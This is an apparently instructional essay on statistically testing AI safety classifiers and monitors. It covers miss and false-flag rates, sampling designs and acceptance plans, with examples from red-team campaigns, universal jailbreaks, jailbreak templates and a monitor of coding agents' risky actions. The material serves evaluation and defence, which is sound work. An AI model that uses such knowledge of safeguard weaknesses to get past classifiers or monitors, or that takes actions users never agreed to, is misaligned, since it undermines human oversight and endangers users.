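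The tester must also decide which system to test. Claude Code's classifier has a fast first stage, which alone misses 6.6% of real dangerous actions and flags 8.5% of harmless ones. A second stage rechecks the flagged actions, and with both stages the miss rate is 17% and the false-flag rate is 0.4%. Only the two-stage rates describe what users get. Some actions, including file edits inside the user's project, never reach the classifier. If one of these does harm, the product has failed, but a test of the classifier alone would not record an error.

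Finally, somebody has to define harm precisely enough for a judge to apply it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action and wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Overwriting a shared code history is harmless if the user asked for it and harmful if the user only said to clean things up. A judge who sees the command without the conversation cannot label it. (A later section deals with judges who get labels wrong.)

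### The population

The population is the full set of cases that the result is supposed to describe. Claude Code's classifier is a good example of how much the choice of population matters, because several groups have tested it on different harmful cases. Anthropic used real incidents and synthetic attempts to leak data, and later planted dangerous commands in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used synthetic cases built to get past the classifier. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave it deliberately ambiguous tasks.

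| Harmful cases | Missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| 52 real incidents | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The classifier changed between some of these tests, which explains part of the spread, but most of it probably comes from differences in the cases tested. Each figure is the correct miss rate for a different population, and with a pass mark of 10%, the classifier would pass on two of the five.

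In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The two estimates can be close, but NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because they account for the choice of items from a larger population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the population its items came from.

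If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input and misses 5 of 100 benchmark cases, its miss rate on that benchmark is exactly 5%, and an OC curve has no uncertainty to describe. Producer's and consumer's risk then make sense only for the wider population of inputs. They also assume that the 100 cases were drawn at random from that population, which is rarely true of a benchmark assembled by hand.

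Some guards vary from run to run, and testing each case several times helps with these. Keller's team fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and separated the variation between questions from the inconsistency of a model's answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the second kind, so running a guard ten times on the same 100 attacks still tests it on only 100 different attacks.

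### Why the test needs two samples

Harmful and harmless cases have separate sampling plans, so the tester has to collect a sample of each.

Harmless cases are easy to get. At the chat service, a random draw of 10,000 exchanges contains only about one harmful exchange. The tester does not have to label them all, because the classifier will flag about 11 and a judge only has to check those 11 for false flags. The occasional harmful exchange among the rest makes no practical difference to the denominator of the false-positive rate.

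The same random draw is impractical for measuring misses. Suppose the plan calls for 132 harmful cases (derived in the section on sample sizes). If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, finding that many at random would mean labelling about 1.3 million exchanges, more than a full day of traffic. At a minute each, the labelling would take 22,000 hours, or about eleven years of work for one person.

A sample drawn only from flagged exchanges can't be used to measure the classifier's miss rate. The classifier caught every harmful case in that sample, so the measured miss rate would be zero however bad the classifier is. It flags about 95 harmful exchanges every day, and the five it misses are among the 998,900 exchanges it lets through.

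### Weighted sampling from traffic

A tester can use a model to identify suspicious cases and sample them more often than others, at known probabilities. To correct for the uneven sampling, the tester weights each sampled case by the inverse of its probability of selection, so a case with a 1 in 5 chance counts as five cases.

Pinterest has run such a system daily for over a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. The company wants to know what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Each item gets a weight

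$$w = C^{\nu}(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where C is the number of views that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant ε keeps every viewed item's weight above zero. The system draws items with probability proportional to w, and a language model labels them under a written policy, with people checking a random part of its work. The final estimate divides each item's contribution by its selection probability. The risk score thus affects how often the system picks an item but cancels out of the expected result.

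Adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, with the same number of labels. Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average, relative to its usual level, using 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. The company keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well the method works for harm as rare as 1 in 10,000.

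Pinterest estimates prevalence, but the same kind of sample gives a miss rate. The tester adds up the weights of the missed harmful cases and divides by the weights of all harmful cases. Suppose a separate model scores one day's traffic at the chat service, and the tester labels half of the high-scoring exchanges, a fifth of the middle group and a hundredth of the rest:

| Risk score | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful cases found | Missed by the classifier | Weight per case |
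|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 18,000 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Low | 900,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The estimate is 40 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 100 harmful exchanges, of which the classifier missed 1 × 5 = 5, so the estimated miss rate is 5%. Without the weights, the estimated miss rate would be 1 in 44, or 2.3%, because obvious cases are over-represented in the sample. The tester needed 32,000 labels, while a plain random sample would have needed about 440,000 to find as many harmful cases.

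This can go badly wrong in the low group. Suppose it contains five more harmful exchanges, all of which the classifier misses. The true miss rate is then 10 in 105, or 9.5%. But each of the five had only a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so about 95% of the time the sample contains none of them, and the tester reports something near 5%. If one is selected, it counts as 100 missed cases and the estimate jumps to 105 in 200, or about 53%. Inverse weighting makes the estimated totals right on average over many repetitions, but someone who runs the test only once can't rely on that average.

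A standard warning sign is the effective sample size, which Pinterest shows on its dashboards. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 44 harmful cases in the table it is

$$\frac{(40\times 2+4\times 5)^2}{40\times 2^2+4\times 5^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{260}\approx 38.$$

Adding the one case with a weight of 100 lowers the effective sample size from 38 to about 4. The effective sample size is calculated only from cases in the sample, so 38 seemed adequate until that case was drawn.

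To reduce the danger when designing the sample, the tester should take scores from a model other than the classifier under test, because the classifier's misses have low scores by definition. Even a different model may share the classifier's blind spots, so the lowest-scoring group needs a reasonable share of the labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two ideas by dividing cases into strata and weighting the draw within each, because stratifying protects against badly calibrated scores. When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, it runs the estimate with both the old and the new scores and checks that the results agree.

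If the tester samples nothing from the low-scoring group, weighting cannot correct for the omission, and the certificate covers only exchanges that the scoring model rated as suspicious.

A weighted sample also does not fit a plan (n, c) directly, because the plan counts all errors equally. One remedy is to discard cases at random until all the remaining ones had the same chance of selection. In the example, the tester would keep a random two fifths of the 40 high-scoring cases, which is 16, and all four from the middle group. The tester can then count every error equally in these 20 cases, treating them as a sample of the harmful exchanges in the top two groups.

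### Incidents, red teams and synthetic cases

Most testers will not label 32,000 exchanges, and an undeployed classifier has no traffic to sample. Testers can instead use harmful cases from other sources, but the results support narrower claims.

The great advantage of past incidents is that they are real. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on its 52 incidents "the honest number". But the incidents came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test covers only harm that people noticed. Unnoticed harm is probably also harder for a classifier to detect, in which case the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

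OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a model that reviews each session after it ends. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently. Treated as a test on incidents, this is a miss rate of zero. But OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's misses on open-ended real traffic without more targeted evaluations and red-teaming. This caution is right, because employees report only what they happen to see, and a monitor could catch all of that while missing most of the risky conduct they don't see.

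Red-team cases come from people or models who try to get past the classifier. Results on these cases apply best to deliberate attackers with similar skill and knowledge. Developers can also learn from the cases, so only held-out ones belong in an acceptance test. After Apollo shared its successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate on this set was 7%, but Anthropic warns against taking that as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Real traffic is not necessarily easier, though, since an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of real incidents.

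Synthetic cases are easy to produce in any number, so they can fill a large sampling plan, but they support claims only about the kinds of cases the generator produces. Yeadon and colleagues avoided planting errors in their physics solutions because, they argued, an inserted flaw might not resemble the mistakes models make. Synthetic cases are most useful for kinds of harm that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

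Testers should use a separate sampling plan for each source and require the classifier to pass all of them. If the sources are pooled, a large supply of easy cases can hide failures on the real ones. For example, pooling Anthropic's 52 incidents and 1,000 synthetic cases would give a miss rate of about 6%, determined almost entirely by the synthetic cases.

### Cases that are not independent

The binomial formula assumes that each case is a separate draw. Harmful cases often come in clusters, because one user sends ten versions of the same request or a red team reuses one trick. If the classifier misses one case in a cluster, it will probably miss the others.

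Similar cases can make a test much less reliable. Suppose the 100 harmful cases in the plan (100, 5) are ten attacks in ten versions each, so alike that the classifier catches or misses all ten versions together. One missed attack then means ten misses and a failed test. A classifier with a 10% miss rate passes only if it catches all ten attacks, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, compared with 6% for independent cases. The chance that a good classifier with a 2% miss rate fails also rises, from 2% to 18%.

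Most clusters are less extreme, and the design effect measures the loss. For clusters of m cases each,

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if results within a cluster are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. Suppose a tester has 200 harmful exchanges from 20 sessions, ten from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 exchanges are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. To match 132 independent cases, the tester would need about 490 exchanges from 49 sessions, or one exchange from each of 132 sessions.

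Taking more exchanges from the same sessions soon adds little information. With 20 sessions and a within-session correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67, however many exchanges the tester adds.

Nobody knows ρ in advance. A pilot sample can give a rough value, and some methods do not need one. To decide whether a model meets a required standard, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, add up the results within each cluster and calculate the uncertainty from how much these totals vary between clusters, without modelling the correlation within clusters. In their simulations, methods that ignored clustering understated the uncertainty, while theirs gave confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as stated. The method needs a large number of clusters, so a tester with only ten should not rely on it. Yeadon's team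 used resampling instead. They had 237 solutions to 79 questions, three for each, so they repeatedly drew questions at random and kept all three solutions to each question together.

Dependence between rows is worst in test sets that a program generates from templates. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an evaluation set for a classifier that judges the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. The set had 17,942 rows, but a generator had built them all from nine sentences by changing greetings, times and closing lines. Bayizere argues that rows built on the same seed phrase are not independent and that the number of distinct sentences determines what the set can show. The design effect supports this argument, because even if the correlation ρ between rows from the same sentence were only 0.1, nine sentences could never be worth more than 90 independent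 cases. Bayizere's acceptance procedure counts sentences, and it returned no verdict on this set.

Bayizere points out that this argument holds only when the template leaves the sentence's syntax and content unchanged. If the template changes either, the rows carry more information than the seed count suggests. Safety tests often fall between these two cases. A jailbreak template, a fixed text designed to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards, can completely change how hard the request is to detect. A set of 50 requests, each placed in 20 templates, therefore provides more evidence than 50 independent cases but much less than 1,000, and its results are correlated by template as well as by request.

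A test specification should set a minimum number of distinct requests, templates and sessions, as well as a number of rows. Bayizere specified a million examples, and his generator produced them in 130 seconds.

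## Choosing the acceptable and rejectable error rates

An acceptance test of a safety classifier starts from four error rates: an acceptable and a rejectable rate each for misses and false flags. People have to choose these rates by considering what happens when the classifier lets a harmful exchange through or stops a harmless one, because statistics cannot determine them.

### From consequences to rates

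At the chat service, 100 harmful exchanges a day come to 36,500 a year. Suppose the service estimates from its records that one missed exchange in 500 leads to a serious injury. Without a classifier, there would be about 73 injuries a year. A classifier with a 5% miss rate would reduce that to three or four, and one with a 1% miss rate would reduce it to less than one. If the managers would withdraw a classifier over three or four injuries a year but would be satisfied with fewer than one, then 5% is their rejectable level and 1% is their acceptable level.

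Reviewers' time limits how many false flags the team can tolerate. Suppose a person checks every flag and the team can handle about 2,100 a day. Roughly 100 of those will be correct, which leaves room for 2,000 false ones, or 0.2% of harmless exchanges. At a rate of 0.3%, the backlog would grow by about 1,000 exchanges a day, and reviewers would reach the truly harmful ones later and later. So 0.2% is the rejectable level. At 0.05%, or about 500 false flags a day, the team would have most of its time free for appeals and unusually busy days, and the managers would gain little from a further reduction.

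| | Acceptable level | Rejectable level |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 1% (1 missed exchange a day) | 5% (5 a day) |
| False-flag rate | 0.05% (about 500 false flags a day) | 0.2% (about 2,000 a day) |

The classifier described earlier, with 5% misses and 0.1% false flags, is at the rejectable level for misses and between the acceptable and rejectable levels for false flags. The managers can tolerate either a pass or a fail in that middle zone. The required sample grows rapidly as the two levels approach each other, which is a reason not to make the zone very narrow.

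The acceptable and rejectable levels are rates, but the managers care about the number of injuries and hours of work. If harmful exchanges doubled to 200 a day, a classifier with a 5% miss rate would miss ten a day instead of five. The test specification should therefore state the traffic and prevalence used to set each level, so that someone can recalculate the level if either changes.

A low average false-flag rate can also hide a high rate for a few users. If 1% of harmless exchanges concern chemistry and they account for all the false flags, an overall rate of 0.2% means that the classifier stops one harmless chemistry question in five. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a milder version of this problem, in which false flags rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A service with many chemists among its users needs a separate false-flag limit for them.

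### The price of a miss in false flags

The two kinds of error can be compared if someone is willing to put a cost on each. With π for prevalence, m for the miss rate and f for the false-flag rate, as before, and with C_M and C_F for the costs of one miss and one false flag, the expected cost per case is

$$\text{expected cost} = \pi\, m\, C_M + (1-\pi)\, f\, C_F.$$

Only the ratio R = C_M / C_F affects the choice between classifiers. The table gives the chat service's daily cost in units of one false flag, for three values of R:

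| Classifier | Misses a day | False flags a day | R = 100 | R = 375 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates acceptable | 1 | 500 | 600 | 875 | 1,500 |
| Few false flags, many misses | 5 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,375 | 5,500 |
| Few misses, many false flags | 1 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,375 | 3,000 |
| Both rates rejectable | 5 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,875 | 7,000 |
| No classifier | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 37,500 | 100,000 |

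The second and third classifiers differ by four misses and 1,500 false flags a day. The extra false flags are justified only if one miss is at least 375 times as bad as one false flag. Managers who find it hard to name R directly may find it easier to decide whether they would put 375 more harmless exchanges through review to stop one more harmful one.

Even the classifier with two rejectable rates is much better than none. It catches 95 harmful exchanges and raises 2,000 false flags, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false flag. "Rejectable" means that the service would rather send the classifier back and use something else in the meantime, such as the previous version or a restriction on risky topics. If the only alternative is no protection, the service may want to deploy a classifier that fails the test.

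The cost formula also gives the best score threshold, provided that the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities. Calibrated means that of all exchanges with a score of 2%, 2% really are harmful. Take an exchange with a probability p of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M} = \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

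With R at 375, the service should flag any exchange with more than a 1 in 376 (about 0.27%) chance of being harmful. Almost all of the least suspicious exchanges it flags will then be harmless. This follows directly from the weight the managers put on a miss, although it looks absurd to a reviewer who sees the exchanges one at a time.

Calibration is easy to get wrong when harm is rare. If the developer calibrated the scores on a test set that was half harmful, they will overstate the probability of harm on live traffic, where harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. The 0.27% threshold is equivalent to odds of 1 to 375 on live traffic, which correspond to odds of about 27 to 1 on the balanced set, so the threshold for those scores should be about 96.4%. Applying the 0.27% threshold to them would flag far too much harmless traffic.

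If the service replaced the four levels with a single limit on the formula's total for both errors, a classifier could make up for many misses by raising very few false flags. At R = 100, a classifier that misses 20 harmful exchanges a day and raises 50 false flags has a total of 2,050 units, slightly less than the 2,100 for one that misses a single exchange and raises 2,000 false flags. A single limit would also depend on the prevalence and on R, which are both open to dispute. With separate limits, the parties can argue about these numbers once, before the test, and leave them out of the pass-fail decision.

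### When a miss could be catastrophic

For harms such as mass casualties, people who agree on the formula may still be unable to agree on the ratio. Suppose a false flag costs $1 and the worst outcome of a miss costs $100 billion. If one missed exchange in a billion leads to that outcome, the expected cost of a miss is $100, and the service should prefer the classifier with few false flags. If one in 100,000 does, the expected cost is $1 million, and blocking all the service's traffic would be slightly cheaper than using even the classifier with few misses. People can't learn from experience which probability is right, because at one miss a day even the higher one implies only one catastrophe in about 270 years.

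One argument for naming a ratio anyway is that every score threshold implies one. A service that flags at a probability of 1% is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false flag, even if nobody has written that down, and writing it down lets critics challenge it. The argument against is that an invented probability makes a guess look like a calculation. For catastrophic harms, a limit on misses that the parties agree on directly is probably easier to defend than one they derive from a ratio nobody can check.

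Anthropic had to make this choice for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false flags and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative it had in mind was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. False flags did biology users little harm compared with that delay, which would have left them without the model entirely, but a lot of harm compared with a precise classifier. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reduced biology-related interventions by about 85%.

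False flags can also do large, hidden harm. The same announcement describes biology and medicine as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, yet the updated safeguards divert work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. If that delays a useful drug, the harm could far exceed one researcher's annoyance. Anyone who counts unlikely catastrophes when estimating the harm from misses should also count the loss of unlikely benefits when estimating the harm from false flags.

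Grading harms by severity narrows the dispute. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Dual-use activities are ones that both attackers and defenders carry out. The classifiers are meant to block the first two categories. They also block a large share of low-risk dual-use requests as a "safety margin", which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as deliberately triggering on requests that are probably benign. A tester could set a strict miss limit for prohibited uses and a looser one for high-risk dual use. Safety-margin blocks on harmless requests should still count as false flags, even though the developer intended them, because they affect the user just as much as unintended blocks.

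Another weakness of the cost formula is that it weights every miss equally. The threat model in *Constitutional Classifiers* is a non-expert who needs reliable, detailed answers at many stages of a scientific process. A single missed answer is worth little to this person compared with a method that works nearly every time. For illustration, the paper assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on its most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting full detail on every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attackers can try again and learn from failures, so the steps are unlikely to be independent. For this kind of harm, a limit on the average miss rate is of little use without a separate test of whether anyone can defeat the classifier consistently.

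### What happens after a flag

The loss from a false flag depends on what the service does next. At the chat service, a false flag takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and delays the user. Other services refuse to answer, close the session or pass the request to another system, and each response justifies a different false-flag limit. If a service can make the loss from a false flag ten times smaller, the formula gives a score threshold about ten times lower, and the classifier catches more harm.

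On Fable 5, a flag usually sends the request to a weaker model from the Opus series. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes several small problems this can cause for users. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. Users who turn off automatic switching get a paused conversation instead. In some categories, Anthropic doesn't charge for a request that it blocks before any output. It does charge in others, including biology, where it says its false-flag rates are lowest.

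*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a rough measure of the loss in quality. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap of about five points only weakly suggests that diverted users get somewhat worse answers, whereas refused users get none.

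This less burdensome response allows more flags. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the chat service's sessions average ten exchanges, a 5% rate would mean 5,000 flagged sessions a day, more than twice what its reviewers can check.

Diversion also reduces the value of a correct flag, because a harmful user still gets an answer from the weaker model unless that model's own safeguards stop it. The cost of a miss in the formula should therefore include only the additional harm that the stronger model makes possible.

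Frequent false flags also have a commercial cost. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This loss grows faster than the number of false flags if customers tolerate one interruption a month but leave after one a day.

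### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The developers of Constitutional Classifiers did not put a price on misses. Like many developers, they capped false flags instead. The system in the January 2025 paper had one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs, each with its own score threshold. The team tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that detected the most attacks while meeting three limits:

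| Harmless test cases | Limit on false flags |
|---|---|
| Longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations | at most 0.5 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
| Single questions from WildChat | at most 5% |
| OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | at most 5 percentage points more than without the classifiers |

This avoids an argument about the value of a life, but it still implies a judgment about how many extra false flags are acceptable to catch one more attack. At the chosen thresholds, slightly looser limits would have caught some more attacks and flagged some more harmless requests. By keeping the limits, the developers treated those catches as not worth the extra false flags, although they never had to state the ratio they would accept.

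The system's rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points amounts to about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 sampled conversations. Anthropic's announcement describes the refusal rate as not significantly higher than without the classifiers. That finding is too weak for an acceptance test, because a small sample can fail to show a significant rise even when the rise is too large for the service. The tester has to compare the rate with a rejectable level chosen in advance. At the chat service, 0.38% would be nearly twice that level.

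The paper's best-known results also describe different classifiers. Testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours attacking an early prototype and found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a domain. But that prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The version with the 0.38-point rise was tested in the paper only against automated attacks, and blocked about 95% of them. Combining the two results would credit one classifier with a record that neither version had. An acceptance test must measure misses and false flags at the same score threshold.

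*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, reports both kinds of result for each of four systems. High-risk vulnerabilities are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions:

| System | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100 |
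| Single classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150 |
| Early two-stage system | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 |
| Final two-stage system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 |

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% equals the chat service's acceptable level, which suggests that the level is achievable. Its first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second, compared with about 10% in the early two-stage system. At the chat service, 5.5% would be 55,000 exchanges a day, too many for reviewers to check, but a first-stage flag requires only some computation. Anthropic explains that this stage can therefore raise more false flags without frustrating users. The 0.2% limit applies to the refusals that users see.

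Much of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% probably came from stricter thresholds and new training, and the two-stage design mainly saved computation. When the team rebuilt the previous design and set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the early two-stage one but uses about an eighth of the computation.

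The refusal figures are proper rates, because a tester can sample from the population of ordinary users. The vulnerability figures measure the effort spent looking for weaknesses. Each of the testers' attempts built on earlier ones, so one success in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean that the classifier misses one harmful exchange in 198,000. Testers attacked the final system for about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

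The result rests on few events, even as a measure of effort. If the final system were as weak as the rebuilt previous design, we would expect testers to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries are independent, they would still find at most one about 12% of the time. For a system as weak as the single classifier, the chance of finding at most one is 48%. The data therefore give some evidence that the final system is stronger than the previous design, and almost none that it is stronger than the single classifier.

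### Who should set the levels

Developers currently set most of these levels themselves and can change them quickly. Anthropic introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier within three weeks of Fable 5's launch, which flagged more harmless coding work, and relaxed its biology classifier in August. It again chose a wide safety margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, though with fewer false flags than Fable 5 had at launch. Levels can also differ between users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model, one with strong safeguards for everybody and another for approved organizations.

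Developers can choose error rates quickly, but they have a conflict of interest. They lose customers over false flags, while strangers may suffer most of the harm from misses, so developers have a reason to set a lenient limit on misses. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows that a company can do the opposite, but outsiders had no agreed number to hold it to.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compares AI regulation in the European Union, China and the United States and finds that no major framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first publicly set a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical test would then establish an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if that bound was within the limit. Setting the maximum and the range is a value judgement, like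 setting a speed limit, and Levy and Perl argue that engineers should not make it quietly on everyone's behalf.

They also show how an authority could divide one limit among several kinds of failure, weighting each by how often it occurs. Suppose 80 of the chat service's 100 daily harmful exchanges concern fraud and 20 concern violence. The service could then allow a miss rate of 5.75% for fraud and 2% for violence and still keep the overall rate at 5%.

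The second stage is less convincing for safety classifiers. It measures failures under random disturbances but does not cover deliberate attacks, and its statistical assumptions often fail for language models. The proposal's main example borrows aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance, but for a failure probability of one in a billion and 99% confidence, it gives more than two quintillion samples. The framework also sets no acceptable error rate, so nothing limits the risk of rejecting a good system. The authors concede that their cautious bounds could make developers abandon systems that are safe enough. Acceptance sampling could replace this stage without changing the first.

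For deliberate attacks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has proposed a different way to base decisions on test results. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a hypothetical developer who first uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates total risk by combining this result with a model of how many people would attempt misuse and how far the extra effort would deter them. The developer compares the risk estimate with a limit set beforehand and updates it during deployment. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* adds five principles and a template meant to standardize such evaluations. This approach suits the red-teaming results above better than a miss rate does, but the risk estimate depends on assumptions about attackers that are hard to check.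 The approach also doesn't specify how high the limit should be.

A law that specifies numbers can still lead to disputes. The European law mentioned earlier, with its levels of 1% and 7% nonconforming, is the Measuring Instruments Directive, which covers products such as electricity meters, taximeters and scales. The dispute over it comes from its wording, which calls for "a probability of acceptance of 95%, with a non-conformity of less than 1%".

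The official guide treats 95% as the maximum probability of accepting a lot with a defect rate of exactly 1%, so such a lot must fail more than 5% of the time. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* shows that this allows the plan (42, 0), which rejects such a lot 34% of the time. *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* treats 95% as the minimum probability of accepting a lot with a defect rate of 1% or less.

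The official reading is closer to the grammar of the sentence, but it has strange results. Suppose an inspector checks every instrument in a lot of 100 and finds one faulty, so the lot is known to be exactly 1% nonconforming. The inspector may not use a rule that accepts this lot, because the rule would accept such lots every time, and the official reading requires them to be accepted less than 95% of the time. The alternative reading gives both sides a guarantee and is the better model for a classifier test. To prevent the same dispute, a specification should state the direction of every limit. For example, a classifier with a miss rate of 1% *or lower* must pass with *at least* a certain probability, and one with a miss rate of 5% *or higher* must pass with *at most* another.

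The directive also uses the same two levels for every instrument it covers. The second paper objects that a wrong reading in a nuclear power plant matters more than a badly marked drinking cup, and suggests stricter levels where errors do more damage. It also says that producers could choose their own producer's risk, since they pay both for larger samples and for good lots that fail. The same division would work for safety classifiers. A regulator, or someone else who answers to the people at risk, would set the rejectable miss rate and the consumer's risk. The developer would choose the acceptable miss rate and the producer's risk, and would pay for a larger sample if it wanted a lower chance of a good classifier failing. The company that runs the service could set most limits on false flags, because it loses the customers they drive away. Somebody else may need to set the limit for groups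 such as biologists, who are too few for their departure to hurt the company.

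## Computing the sample size and the number of errors allowed

For the chat service, the acceptable and rejectable levels are 1% and 5% for misses, and 0.05% and 0.2% for false flags. Before a tester can turn these into sampling plans, the service must also choose the producer's risk and the consumer's risk, which industry usually sets at 5% and 10%. *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, food inspection guidance from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives these as the typical values, and the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* attributes them to experience. With these risks, a classifier exactly at the acceptable level fails at most one time in 20, and one exactly at the rejectable level passes at most one time in ten.

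The public bears the larger of the two risks, which may seem odd for a safety test. The same chapter suggests a smaller consumer's risk where defects have serious consequences, and this requires fairly few extra test cases, as the miss-rate plan below shows.

### The search for the smallest plan

If the true error rate is p, a plan (n, c) accepts with probability

$$P_{\text{accept}}(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

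Write p₁ for the acceptable level, p₂ for the rejectable level, α for the producer's risk and β for the consumer's risk. The plan has to satisfy two conditions:

$$P_{\text{accept}}(p_1) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{accept}}(p_2) \le \beta.$$

NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes this as choosing two points on the OC curve and solving for the plan whose curve goes through them. Since n and c are whole numbers, a curve rarely hits both points exactly, so the tester looks for the smallest n that does at least as well as both. A short search finds it:

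1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the smallest n for which a classifier at the rejectable level passes with probability β or less.
3. Calculate how often a classifier at the acceptable level passes this plan. If the answer is 1 − α or more, stop.
4. Otherwise, raise c by one and go back to step 2.

The search works because, for a given c, testing more cases makes every classifier less likely to pass. Step 2 gives the smallest n that still protects the consumer, so if a good classifier fails too often with that n, it would fail even more often with a larger one. Each increase in c also requires a larger n, so the first plan that meets both conditions is the smallest.

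Kiermeier (2008), in *Visualising and Assessing Acceptance Sampling Plans*, describes a free package for the statistical language R that does the same job. Its search starts at n = 1 and increases n until a plan meets both conditions. OriginLab's *Algorithm for Acceptance Sampling Analysis* misprints the first condition, so anyone using it to write their own version should be careful. As printed, the condition requires a plan to accept a product at the acceptable level less than 5% of the time.

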